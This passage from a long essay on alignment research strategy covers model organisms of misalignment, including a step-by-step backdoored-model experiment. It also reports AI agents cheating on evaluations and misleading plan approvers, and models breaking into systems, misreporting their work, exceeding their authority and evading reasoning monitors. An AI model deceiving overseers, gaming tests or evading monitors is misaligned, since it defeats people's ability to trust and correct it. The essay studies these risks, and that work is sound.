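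The AI reviewers available to the agents raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. One reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports. Each agent had used less than half of its budget for model calls when it stopped.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is a useful comparison because it also used Claude Opus 4.8. The model could improve a score over hundreds of attempts but could not tell when an open question needed a different approach. Wentworth had predicted something similar in the comments on his post. When a reader asked whether breakthroughs in physics or biology would show that AI could produce more than slop, he replied that he expected impressive results in fields where people can check the answer but slop in alignment, because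 training rewards whatever convinces the evaluators.

However, the reviewers saw at once that the two failed papers were bad, so these papers were not the kind of slop that he fears. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, an advantage nobody will have when an AI proposes a way to align a superintelligence. The study therefore shows that agents often do poor open-ended research, but not how often they would fool the people judging it.

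Kirgis and colleagues also looked at only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw mostly the same failures, although that agent spent its money too quickly instead of too slowly. They had not yet tested the strongest models available.

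The two studies should change different parts of the estimate. Suppose sound alignment research has two components, fixing failures that people can measure and finding ones that nobody has measured yet. Before 2026, a funder might have given early systems a 60 percent chance of being able to do the first, a 20 percent chance of the second, and a 12 percent chance of both. The results of Chen and colleagues might raise the first figure to 90 percent, while those of Kirgis and colleagues give no reason to raise the second. The chance of sound research then becomes 18 percent, and the chance of survival in the linked model rises from 5.0 to 7.1 percent. Doubling the second figure to 40 percent would then raise the chance of survival to 13.2 percent. Once agents can do the measurable part well, human research becomes more valuable on the part they do badly.

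### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why this second part is so difficult. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, and three of them helped write its debate sketch. They describe three ways automated alignment research can fail. A scheming system may sabotage it. The system and its human colleagues may fail to find a solution and know it. Or they may produce a convincing safety assessment with an error nobody has noticed. The third possibility is close to Wentworth's, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could be catastrophic even if no system ever schemes.

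In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but in alignment the experiment that exposes a mistake may be the release of a dangerous system. Until then, researchers have to judge how well results on proxy tasks apply to the real system. People often make systematic errors in these judgements, so an AI trained on their approval learns to make the same errors.

The final assessment may be wrong even if every individual study is right. Suppose a company has three tests for misalignment, and each misses a misaligned model 10 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, all three miss it 0.1 percent of the time. But if half of each test's misses come from one shared false assumption, all three miss it about 5 percent of the time. Automated researchers could make this worse, because copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes. They would also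 produce far more studies, with more hidden connections that people could miss.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to train AI systems on research tasks that people can check, then predict how well the skill will carry over to tasks they can't. The other is to improve people's judgement with methods such as debate, though they warn that existing methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Both solutions are difficult, and neither is a form of AI control. If undetected errors are the main danger, this supports Wentworth's view of where most of the risk lies.

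The experiments with automated researchers also give some support to Shlegeris. Chen and colleagues found that 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, involved cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, agents tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of the winning methods they reported came from cheating. But they found the cheating largely by reading the agents' reasoning, and they say that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A system that tried harder could manipulate the tests or choose which results to show, so people could not rely on the scores even for problems that are easy to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that automated researchers could also search for better control methods. This would be possible because researchers have begun to build benchmarks for detecting sabotage.

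## Demonstrations and evaluations that aim to change decisions

Some alignment research aims to reduce risk entirely by giving a company's managers or a government evidence that changes their decisions. This evidence comes mainly from evaluations and from demonstrations that a failure can happen. For example, a benchmark for detecting sabotage lowers the risk only if somebody acts when a model fails it.

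### Building misaligned models on purpose

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) proposed training models to misbehave in known ways and then studying them. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compared this to scientists giving mice a disease in order to understand it.

In 2023 nobody had strong evidence of the failures that worried alignment researchers most, such as scheming, and researchers were choosing agendas largely on philosophical grounds. Testing ordinary models for deception wasn't enough, because a good deceiver would pass. If researchers built a deceptive model themselves, they would know in advance what a test should find.

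One of the proposed experiments goes like this:

1. Researchers instruct a model to pursue a bad goal, such as telling users that it hates them once it is in real use.
2. They label every conversation as training or deployment, and tell the model what the labels mean.
3. They give the model a private scratchpad, and remove its notes before anything scores the answer. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the notes to look innocent.
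4. They train the model with RLHF to be helpful, harmless and honest.
5. They change the label to deployment and see whether the model turns hostile.

If a model misbehaves when researchers instruct it to pursue a goal and label which conversations are real use, they repeat the experiment with less help. They might train the goal into the model so that it no longer needs the instruction, or drop the labels and let the model work out from the conversation whether it is in real use. The amount of help a model needs is a rough measure of how far away the failure is. The failure is furthest away when a model misbehaves only because researchers told it to. It is closer when the model misbehaves in conditions they chose to make this likely, closer still when it misbehaves after ordinary training, and closest when it misbehaves even though its developers trained it not to.

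Hubinger and others at Anthropic later published two papers under this agenda, including the "sleeper agents" study, and he discusses both in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The method has also helped to explain surprising results. Researchers found that training a model on narrowly harmful data can make it misaligned in general, which experts surveyed beforehand had not expected. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues used new datasets to build models with this trait so that others could study it.

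A failure that researchers deliberately produce in a model may differ from one that arises on its own, and a fix for the first may not work on the second. Hubinger and colleagues call this a real risk and would reduce it by producing the same failure in many different ways.

They also considered the danger that a deliberately misaligned model might do harm. They answered that the models of 2023 were too weak, since even the best failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help. That answer is less convincing now, because OpenAI believes that its Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Researchers can still use smaller models, but then they have to argue that the results apply to larger ones.

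### Scientific and persuasive uses

Researchers also use demonstrations and evaluations scientifically, to find out what causes a failure and what stops it. They can vary how much a model knows about its situation, or how often training rewarded the wrong behaviour, and record when the failure appears. They can also test whether interpretability tools or RLHF work against a known deception. Much of this research supports the direct route because it shows which safety techniques work. It also gives automated researchers failures that can be scored, which are the kind they work on best.

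Demonstrations and evaluations can be used to persuade companies and governments to accept costly requests, such as pausing the growth of their models or giving up a powerful but risky training method. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed on partly because scientists agreed about which chemicals were damaging the ozone layer.

One commenter on their post warned that the two aims might diverge, because a frightening example may be easier to produce than one that helps align a superhuman model. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much evidence a frightening example provides. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10 percent chance that scheming is a serious problem. Researchers then train a model to scheme, and it does. If this result has a 90 percent chance when the problem is serious and a 60 percent chance when it isn't, the manager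 should raise the estimate only to 14 percent. Now suppose instead that a model schemes although its developers trained it not to, and that this result has a 30 percent chance if the problem is serious and a 1 percent chance otherwise. The manager should raise the estimate from 10 to 77 percent.

The same figures weaken one argument for the agenda. Hubinger and colleagues say the work makes people safer even if it fails, because difficulty in producing misaligned models would show that alignment is easier than expected. But if nobody obtains the more realistic result, the manager's estimate should fall only from 10 percent to about 7. Hubinger and colleagues also admit that an already deceptive model might not reveal itself in the experiment.

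Commenters disagreed about how much the less realistic experiments reveal. One thought that any experiment in which researchers steer the model shows what it can do but very little about what it "wants". Another thought that the amount of steering needed was itself informative. For example, a model trained on easy maths problems with perfect answers might learn to answer correctly, or to answer as a 12-year-old would, with mistakes on harder problems. Researchers can measure how much steering it takes before the model learns to answer like the child. This seems a reasonable way to compare two training methods, but it would be hard to turn the result into a probability that a commercial model is scheming.

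### From a finding to a decision

The evidence route has five links of its own:

1. The finding is sound.
2. It reaches the people who make the decision.
3. They take it seriously.
4. They are able to act on it.
5. Rivals do not cancel the effect by carrying on.

A company's own testers have an advantage at the second link because they can report directly to the people in charge. Outsiders depend on publication and on what companies choose to disclose. Policy institutes pass some of the research on. For example, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, includes a set of misalignment case studies. But Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay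 in training company's latest AI model*.

The sceptics mostly doubt the third and fourth links. One commenter on the 2023 post predicted that people working on capabilities would dismiss every example as "not real misalignment". Researchers had already shown several kinds of misalignment that theory had predicted, and he thought AI companies would not care until somebody died.

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris doubted that catching AI systems trying to escape would convince their developers to slow down or withdraw them. A company might fix the security hole that the system had used and keep the system running, particularly if it was doing valuable work. Few findings could be more alarming, so this case is a hard test of whether evidence can change developers' decisions.

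Shah's argument about audits depends on the fifth link, because an audit that stops one company gains little time if the others continue.

### The decisions of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made five decisions in the second half of 2026 that bear on these forecasts.

| Decision | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules | An evaluation of the model's hacking ability | Work resumed piece by piece as it met the new rules |
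| Announced 18 August: OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and holds back its largest run | The Hugging Face breach and the same evaluation | The large run restarted on 28 August |
| September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Incidents involving its agents | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| 28 September: OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
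| 30 November: Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models and delays the next training run by six weeks | Precaution, not a specific risk | Training is due to start in January |

The effects of research and incidents are hardest to separate in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names both as causes of the slowdown. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, and before the evaluation result, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on tasks where they could run code or use tools with internet access, so the breach was enough to cause this first restriction. Because of the evaluation, OpenAI also began on 7 August to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. A source told Axios, for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that the breach had started a broader change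 in how the AI labs thought about scaling safely.

The evaluation had an advantage over most research because OpenAI had already defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The testers therefore did not have to persuade anybody that such an ability would be serious. They also did not have to show that Astra had it, because OpenAI acted once it could not "rule out" the possibility, as it told Axios.

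Incidents prompted OpenAI's September pause. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, connects it with agents that had accessed government websites without permission. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces it to a model that had gained limited internet access. Neither account cites a research finding as the cause.

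The best case for this kind of research is OpenAI's decision to give up a planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in the company's own tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes failing to disclose accurately what it had done, and that it tended to exceed its authority without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

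But OpenAI was also under other pressure that week. Training of its best models was still on hold, and its executives were about to meet President Trump. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, a Senate hearing on rogue AI was days away, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing models without outside safety checks. The test results might have had less effect without these other pressures. They also mattered commercially, as RLHF's did, because customers dislike a model that goes beyond its instructions and misreports its work.

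OpenAI's managers acted on incidents and on tests of models they were planning to use or sell, and the company did not cite a model organism among its reasons. The commenter's forecast therefore looks partly right, since a failure is much harder to dismiss as artificial when it happens in the product itself. Model organisms may still have influenced how the testers worked or how readily managers believed them, but any such influence would be hard to trace.

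Research and incidents also overlap more than the table suggests. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, and Anthropic found three similar cases of its own by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

No particular test or incident prompted Anthropic's November decision, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei called the six-week delay proactive. The company is using it to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. If evidence contributed, it did so gradually, through months of reports about several companies. That is closer to the persuasion Hubinger and colleagues hoped for in 2023, although incidents supplied much of the evidence.

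### How far the decisions went

The decisions show that companies will give up time and money because of evidence of misalignment, which is more than the most pessimistic forecasts predicted. But Shlegeris's doubts about whether developers would slow down or withdraw their systems look fairly sound. OpenAI's training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on products continued during the August pause. None of the five decisions involved withdrawing a model that customers were already using.

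OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That is close to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from being released. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he regards similar scores as losing ground.

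That is a problem for the first link, because evidence can also persuade a company to go ahead. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation and planted tempting targets around them to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents this result as part of the evidence that Astra was ready for release. If Astra recognised the trap, its score of zero is much weaker evidence, as was Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0 percent on Anthropic's tests.

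Releases continued after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than two weeks before Anthropic announced its own pause. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises an Axios investigation, reports that by late November employees of both companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. Neither company had announced a general halt.

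Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. A researcher who hopes to cause a long pause through evidence therefore has to change Amodei's mind about safety or about competition with authoritarian states, and a demonstration that one model is misaligned addresses only safety.

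### Speed, dependence and checking

The indirect route can be very fast. OpenAI changed its rules on the day it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, whereas RLHF took more than four years to get from a paper to the company's default product. This change was fast because the tests were run on a finished model just before a decision that somebody had to make anyway. Hubinger and colleagues noted that a new demonstration might take only a day to build. The scientific consensus they wanted from such demonstrations takes much longer.

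Direct techniques can also spread quickly once they exist and someone has a reason to pay for them. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August starts with classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token, much like the probes that interpretability researchers had studied for years. More expensive systems then investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The breach and the evaluation gave OpenAI a reason to pay that much, and earlier monitoring research gave it techniques it could install within weeks.

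Both routes depend on other people, but require different things of them. An engineering team can adopt a monitor while the company goes on training and selling models, and the monitor still works if rivals do nothing. Acting on evidence usually means giving up a launch or a training run, which is a greater sacrifice if competitors do not do the same. But one convincing finding could lead a government to impose rules on every company at once. Members of Congress called for new measures after the incidents of 2026, but the companies themselves made the decisions in the table.

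It is easier to see that evidence has affected decisions than to explain why. OpenAI gave two reasons for its pause in August, and nobody can know whether it would have paused without the breach. Outsiders may also be unable to verify the resulting changes. METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their review in October.

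Researchers can at least measure whether a direct technique works on a current model, and a model organism lets them do so against a known answer, but they still have to guess whether it will work on a later model. Researchers on the indirect route could aim for a written rule, agreed beforehand, that a certain test result will trigger a certain action. This is a more modest target than a pause, and anyone can check whether such a rule exists. OpenAI's Critical threshold shows that one can work before there is proof. The threshold has no obvious equivalent for deception, where OpenAI had only Jain's "bar" and a judgement about whether the model had met it.

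## The Shallow Reviews and the mapping of agendas to problems

Google DeepMind's safety plan starts from threats and derives the research needed to address them. The Shallow Reviews start instead from the technical safety research already under way, which they list each year. Since 2024 they have also included guesses about which problems, from a fixed list, each agenda might help solve. Readers can then count how many agendas address each problem and look for gaps. Gavin, the first edition's lead author, justified the project in 2023 by arguing that nobody can improve how the field divides its resources without knowing how it divides them now.

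### How the reviewers describe an agenda

The reviewers call their work shallow because they aren't specialists in most of what they cover. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. Gavin warned that the 2023 edition probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

Arb Research, which produced the 2025 edition, used software to collect more than 3,000 links and a language model to presort them, then went through the results by hand. The finished review has about 800 links, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers estimate that the field grew by around 20 percent a year over that time, but they also searched more thoroughly, so the number of links is a poor measure of growth.

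An entry names the people, recent papers, funders and published critiques of an agenda. Four other fields are more useful for comparing agendas:

- Theory of change: usually a sentence or two.
- Problems: which of 13 listed problems the agenda would affect if it succeeded.
- Target case: how difficult alignment would have to be for the agenda to be the right response.
- Staff: an estimate of the equivalent number of full-time researchers.

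The 2023 edition had only the theory of change and the staff estimate. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) added the other two fields, and the reviewers describe their entries there as best guesses.

The target cases come from the researcher Richard Ngo. The name "average case" is confusing because it covers the favourable end of the scale, which the 2024 edition called "optimistic". In this case, models' written reasoning is honest, training on human text already gives them roughly the right values, and they would find it hard to deceive people on the first attempt. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive people from the start and hide messages in ordinary text. The "pessimistic" case covers everything in between.

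### The thirteen problems

The list of problems comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad who works on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. He published it in August 2023 under a title that also mentioned his ideas for solving them. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) calls the list "noncanonical" and explains that the problems belong to one view of the field, which the reviewers label orthodox.

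| Problem | Agendas in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The goals a model learns in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool the people supervising it | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify, and small errors could be catastrophic | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software supervising it | 13 |
| Almost any goal gives an advanced AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources | 8 |
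| A confined AI might get out, for instance by tricking staff | 8 |
| An AI with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| The way people prevent a catastrophe should be fair and should not concentrate power | 4 |
| People may be unable to bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| An AI with a humanlike mind is not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may release an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
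| Preventing a catastrophe may itself take dangerous AI capabilities | 1 |
| Plans good enough to prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

An agenda can count towards several problems. The counts add up to 128, and the top three problems account for 79 of them, or 62 percent.

The bottom of the table mostly reflects what the reviewers chose to cover, not which problems are neglected. They leave out policy and strategy, where much of the work on fairness and competition takes place. In 2024 they said that the problem of overly complex plans was largely outside their scope, and that three others (dangerous capabilities, unsafe release by someone else, and fairness) appeared rarely and with large margins of error.

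The count of six agendas for resisting correction is more informative, because technical alignment researchers have worked on this problem for years under the name of corrigibility. But at least two of the six approach it indirectly. One aims to align AI with the roles people play in their best practices and institutions, and the other aims to align whole systems of people and AI. These two agendas together have only about 10 to 15 researchers.

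The next table gives the 2025 entries for four contrasting agendas, with staff figures from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety database.

| Agenda | Target case | Staff | Problems it might help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation engineering: changing a model's internal signals to steer its output | Average | 20–100 | Specifying values |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring: reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent | Average | 10–100 | Fooling people; hacking supervisors; escape |
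| Natural abstractions: finding concepts that any capable mind would learn | Worst | 1–10 | Self-protection and resources; fooling people; bargaining |
| Guaranteed-safe AI: accepting only outputs that meet a formal safety specification | Worst | 10–100 | New situations; fooling people; specifying values; bargaining; escape |

Guaranteed-safe AI is matched to many problems partly because Dalrymple, who works in that field, wrote the list of core problems and naturally included the ones he thinks it can solve. But three small agendas about groups of AI systems and people, each with ten researchers or fewer, are also matched to five problems. An agenda with a broad ambition can easily be matched to many problems because the reviewers assume that it succeeds.

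The reviewers' guesses can change a lot from year to year. In 2024 they thought activation engineering could help with five problems and listed its target case as pessimistic. In 2025 they listed only one problem and the average case. The technique itself is unlikely to have become that much less useful in a year.

Researchers have also found mistakes in their own entries. In 2024 Alex Altair objected to the reviewers' assumption that his work on the mathematics of agents addressed the problem of bargaining with a superintelligence. He wanted to understand the problems better so that others could solve or avoid them. He also changed the target case from worst to pessimistic and the staff from "1–10" to 2, and the reviewers accepted the corrections. A commenter on *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* noted that three papers in the entry for the company AE Studio had correct links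 but invented titles, and that the one critique listed did not exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the errors. The reviewers say they wrote the review themselves and gave models only simple tasks, one at a time.

### One theory of change for a whole family

The theories of change are uneven as well. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) is the entry for steering, the kind of technique that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its theory of change is a string of assumptions:

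1. Today's language models do not seem very dangerous.
2. They might nevertheless develop into AGI.
3. Progress is generally smooth.
4. Dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment.
5. Training does not produce a mesa-optimiser, meaning a model that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own.
6. A model would find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt, without practice.
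7. Models learn roughly the same basic concepts as people.
8. A model that has learned to imitate text does not contain simulated characters with their own goals.
9. Errors in the training data still leave room for the model to learn what people really prefer.
10. Alignment is a superficial feature of a model, so developers can add it with light adjustments.
11. Training a model towards what people want also steers it away from what they don't want.
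12. People can perhaps partly read a model's thoughts.

None of these is about steering. Several also appear in the reviewers' definition of the average case, so the theory of change mostly repeats the target case. It describes a world in which gentle methods would be sufficient, but not how steering would help there. Explaining that would require other assumptions, for instance that a model represents a concept such as deception in a way researchers can find, and that suppressing that representation does not just move the deception elsewhere.

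Some of the assumptions also look worse now. The break-ins of 2026 make it harder to say that language models don't seem very dangerous. The assumption that alignment is superficial raises a problem, because users can remove a thin layer of good behaviour from a model with public weights by training it a little further.

If all 12 assumptions had to hold, and each had an independent 90 percent chance, the theory would have a 28 percent chance of being right. That estimate is probably too low, because the assumptions tend to be true or false together and steering could be useful even if several were false.

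The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's entry *Inoculation prompting* (2025) has the same theory of change, word for word. Inoculation prompting is a way of training a model on data that contain some bad behaviour. A model that learns to cheat on a programming task may become more inclined to behave badly in general. Researchers therefore ask for the cheating in the training prompt, so that the model learns to cheat on request rather than learning cheating as part of its character.

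A reader could turn this into a specific theory of change, in which some cheating always gets through in training, cheating spreads to worse behaviour, and an instruction in the prompt stops that spread. That theory conflicts with the one in the entry. If training a model towards what people want reliably kept it from doing what they don't want, inoculation would be much less necessary.

The reviewers wrote the shared text for a family of methods. In the long version of the 2025 review, it appears once, as the "general theory of change" for iterative alignment, a category that covers everything that nudges a model by optimising its output, including RLHF. The website repeats the text in its entries for individual techniques.

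The people doing the work did not write this text. In 2023 Gavin listed most of these points as "imputed assumptions" and remarked that he had not seen any of the laboratories state them. He also gave a more charitable theory that needs far fewer assumptions. Under it, developers can observe and correct some of the ways in which training goes too far, which might make models less likely to pick up the wrong goals. The 2024 edition still marked the theory as imputed, but the 2025 entries for steering and inoculation prompting do not, so someone who reads only one of those entries could easily mistake the theory for the researchers' own.

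Activation engineering, which largely overlaps with steering, has a separate entry with its own modest but specific theory of impact. In this theory, researchers can intervene in a model to test their explanations of it, or to encourage good behaviour as another layer of defence on top of ordinary training.

### Techniques and the conditions that defeat them

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from defence in depth, the practice in nuclear power and other dangerous industries of using several protections in case one fails. As with a company's overlapping tests for misalignment, extra protections help little if they fail in the same circumstances as the others, so Dung and Mai look for the conditions under which each alignment technique fails.

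Dung and Mai chose seven techniques and seven conditions, and argued from the literature whether each condition could defeat each technique. They ran no experiments. The conditions are these:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay the alignment tax or the technique's other costs.
- Capability jump: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden leaps.
- Early deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
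- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine the oversight of one by another.
- Emergent misalignment: training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Bad generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Earlier sections covered four of the techniques: RLHF, debate, weak-to-strong training (in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one) and iterated amplification. Of the others, RLAIF replaces human feedback with feedback from an AI system that follows written principles. Representation engineering works much like steering. Scientist AI would answer questions and report its uncertainty, but would not pursue goals.

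In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
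| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The main finding is that the cheap techniques would fail in nearly all the same ways. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training all adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities, and depend on somebody being able to judge its work. The only difference is that collusion cannot affect RLHF, because people give the feedback. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these failures but cost much more. Nobody has trained a leading model with iterated amplification, which needs a person to break every task into parts. Bad generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques, so Dung and Mai consider it one of the field's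 most pressing research areas.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters when choosing a combination of techniques. Suppose bad generalisation has a 20 percent chance of occurring and the other conditions 10 percent each, all independently, and that a condition always defeats the techniques marked "yes". Ignoring the safety tax, RLHF then fails 47.5 percent of the time. Adding weak-to-strong training doesn't lower this figure, because every condition that defeats RLHF also defeats weak-to-strong training.

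Dung and Mai's favoured pair, representation engineering and debate, does better. Representation engineering alone fails 28 percent of the time, and adding debate reduces this to about 23 percent. Nearly all the remaining failures come from bad generalisation, the only condition under which both fail. Halving the chance of bad generalisation would reduce the pair's failure rate to about 13 percent.

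Representation engineering and debate may be hard to combine, however. Representation engineering works on a finished model, but Dung and Mai note that debate assumes a model learns its abilities and its alignment together. As far as they knew, nobody had built debate into a highly capable general system. They want AI companies to study whether a small amount of debate training would be enough.

Several cells in the table are also doubtful. Dung and Mai mark early deception and collusion as "no" for iterated amplification, but they write that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Changing those two cells would give iterated amplification four weaknesses instead of two. Dung and Mai also call a capability jump a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but mark it unclear in the table.

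## Questionnaires and surveys that score research areas

Dung and Mai gave each technique a yes or a no, which is little help to a funder deciding whether debate deserves more money than interpretability. Other researchers have tried to put research areas on a common scale. One rated ten areas himself in 2020, a 2022 questionnaire is for researchers to examine their own papers, and a 2025 survey averages the judgements of 53 experts.

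### Critch's ratings

Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gave ten research areas scores out of 10 on three criteria in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020).

- Helpfulness: how much further work in the area would reduce existential risk, allowing for the fact that other people may use the results for their own purposes.
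- Educational value: how much a researcher who worries about existential risk would learn by working in the area.
- Neglect: how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks the problem needs. He gave marks for 2015 and 2020 and a forecast for 2030.

He called the marks entirely subjective and deliberately ignored other researchers' opinions.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
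|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability: making it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice: algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
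| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning, which includes RLHF | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Critch gave the two lowest helpfulness scores to areas that many alignment researchers would rank near the top. He thought companies would mostly use progress in these areas to release AI products sooner, leaving society less time to agree on treaties.

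Paul Christiano objected in the comments that this depends on how companies decide when to release a system. Suppose a system's reliability and speed both start at 3 points and rise by 1 point a year. A company that waits for a reliability of 5 releases the system after two years. If research makes reliability rise by 3 points a year, the company releases it after eight months, with the same reliability. Critch assumed that companies decide this way. Christiano found it more plausible that they weigh several qualities together. If the company instead waits until the two scores add up to 10, the same research shortens the wait from two years to one, but it also raises reliability at release from 5 to 6. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he treats it as the only factor.

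### Obedient systems and collective harm

Critch estimates that about half of his motive for writing was a worry that alignment research concentrates on getting one AI system to do what one person wants. Even if every company had an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly, each system might pollute a little more or take slightly bigger risks to keep up with rivals, and together they might cause a disaster that no owner asked for. Critch thinks such harm is especially hard to prevent because legal systems deal best with cases where one party is responsible. He also expects AI systems to act in ways too fast and complicated for people to follow.

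He illustrates the scale of the problem with an operation repeated a million times, such as a person handing a task to an AI. To be just 55 percent sure that none of the repetitions ends in disaster, people would have to be 99.99994 percent sure that each one won't.

Christiano agreed that aligning individual systems would leave many problems unsolved, but he saw some default ways of handling them. Firms and governments could use aligned AI as they use other tools, and systems that represent individual people could take part in markets and democracies. He thought improving institutions was among the most important things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not make society better able to survive and might hasten its destruction. He wanted developers to build systems that fit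 into society from the start, which to him meant that outsiders could see what the systems were doing and that it was fair.

Critch's high marks reflect his view that technical research helps most by preparing for "governance demands", his term for public pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects. Companies can dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary technique is ten years away, but this is harder if researchers have already published a solution. He gave interpretability an 8 partly because it could help rival companies and countries trust each other enough to sign treaties, which he thought might be its most important use. Nanda's discussion group ranked a very similar route to impact last of 19.

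Daniel Filan, another commenter, thought the essay assumed too readily that demands for accountability are good. Established companies, for example, can capture a regulator and get rules that keep out competitors. He wanted researchers to help only with demands that deserve it.

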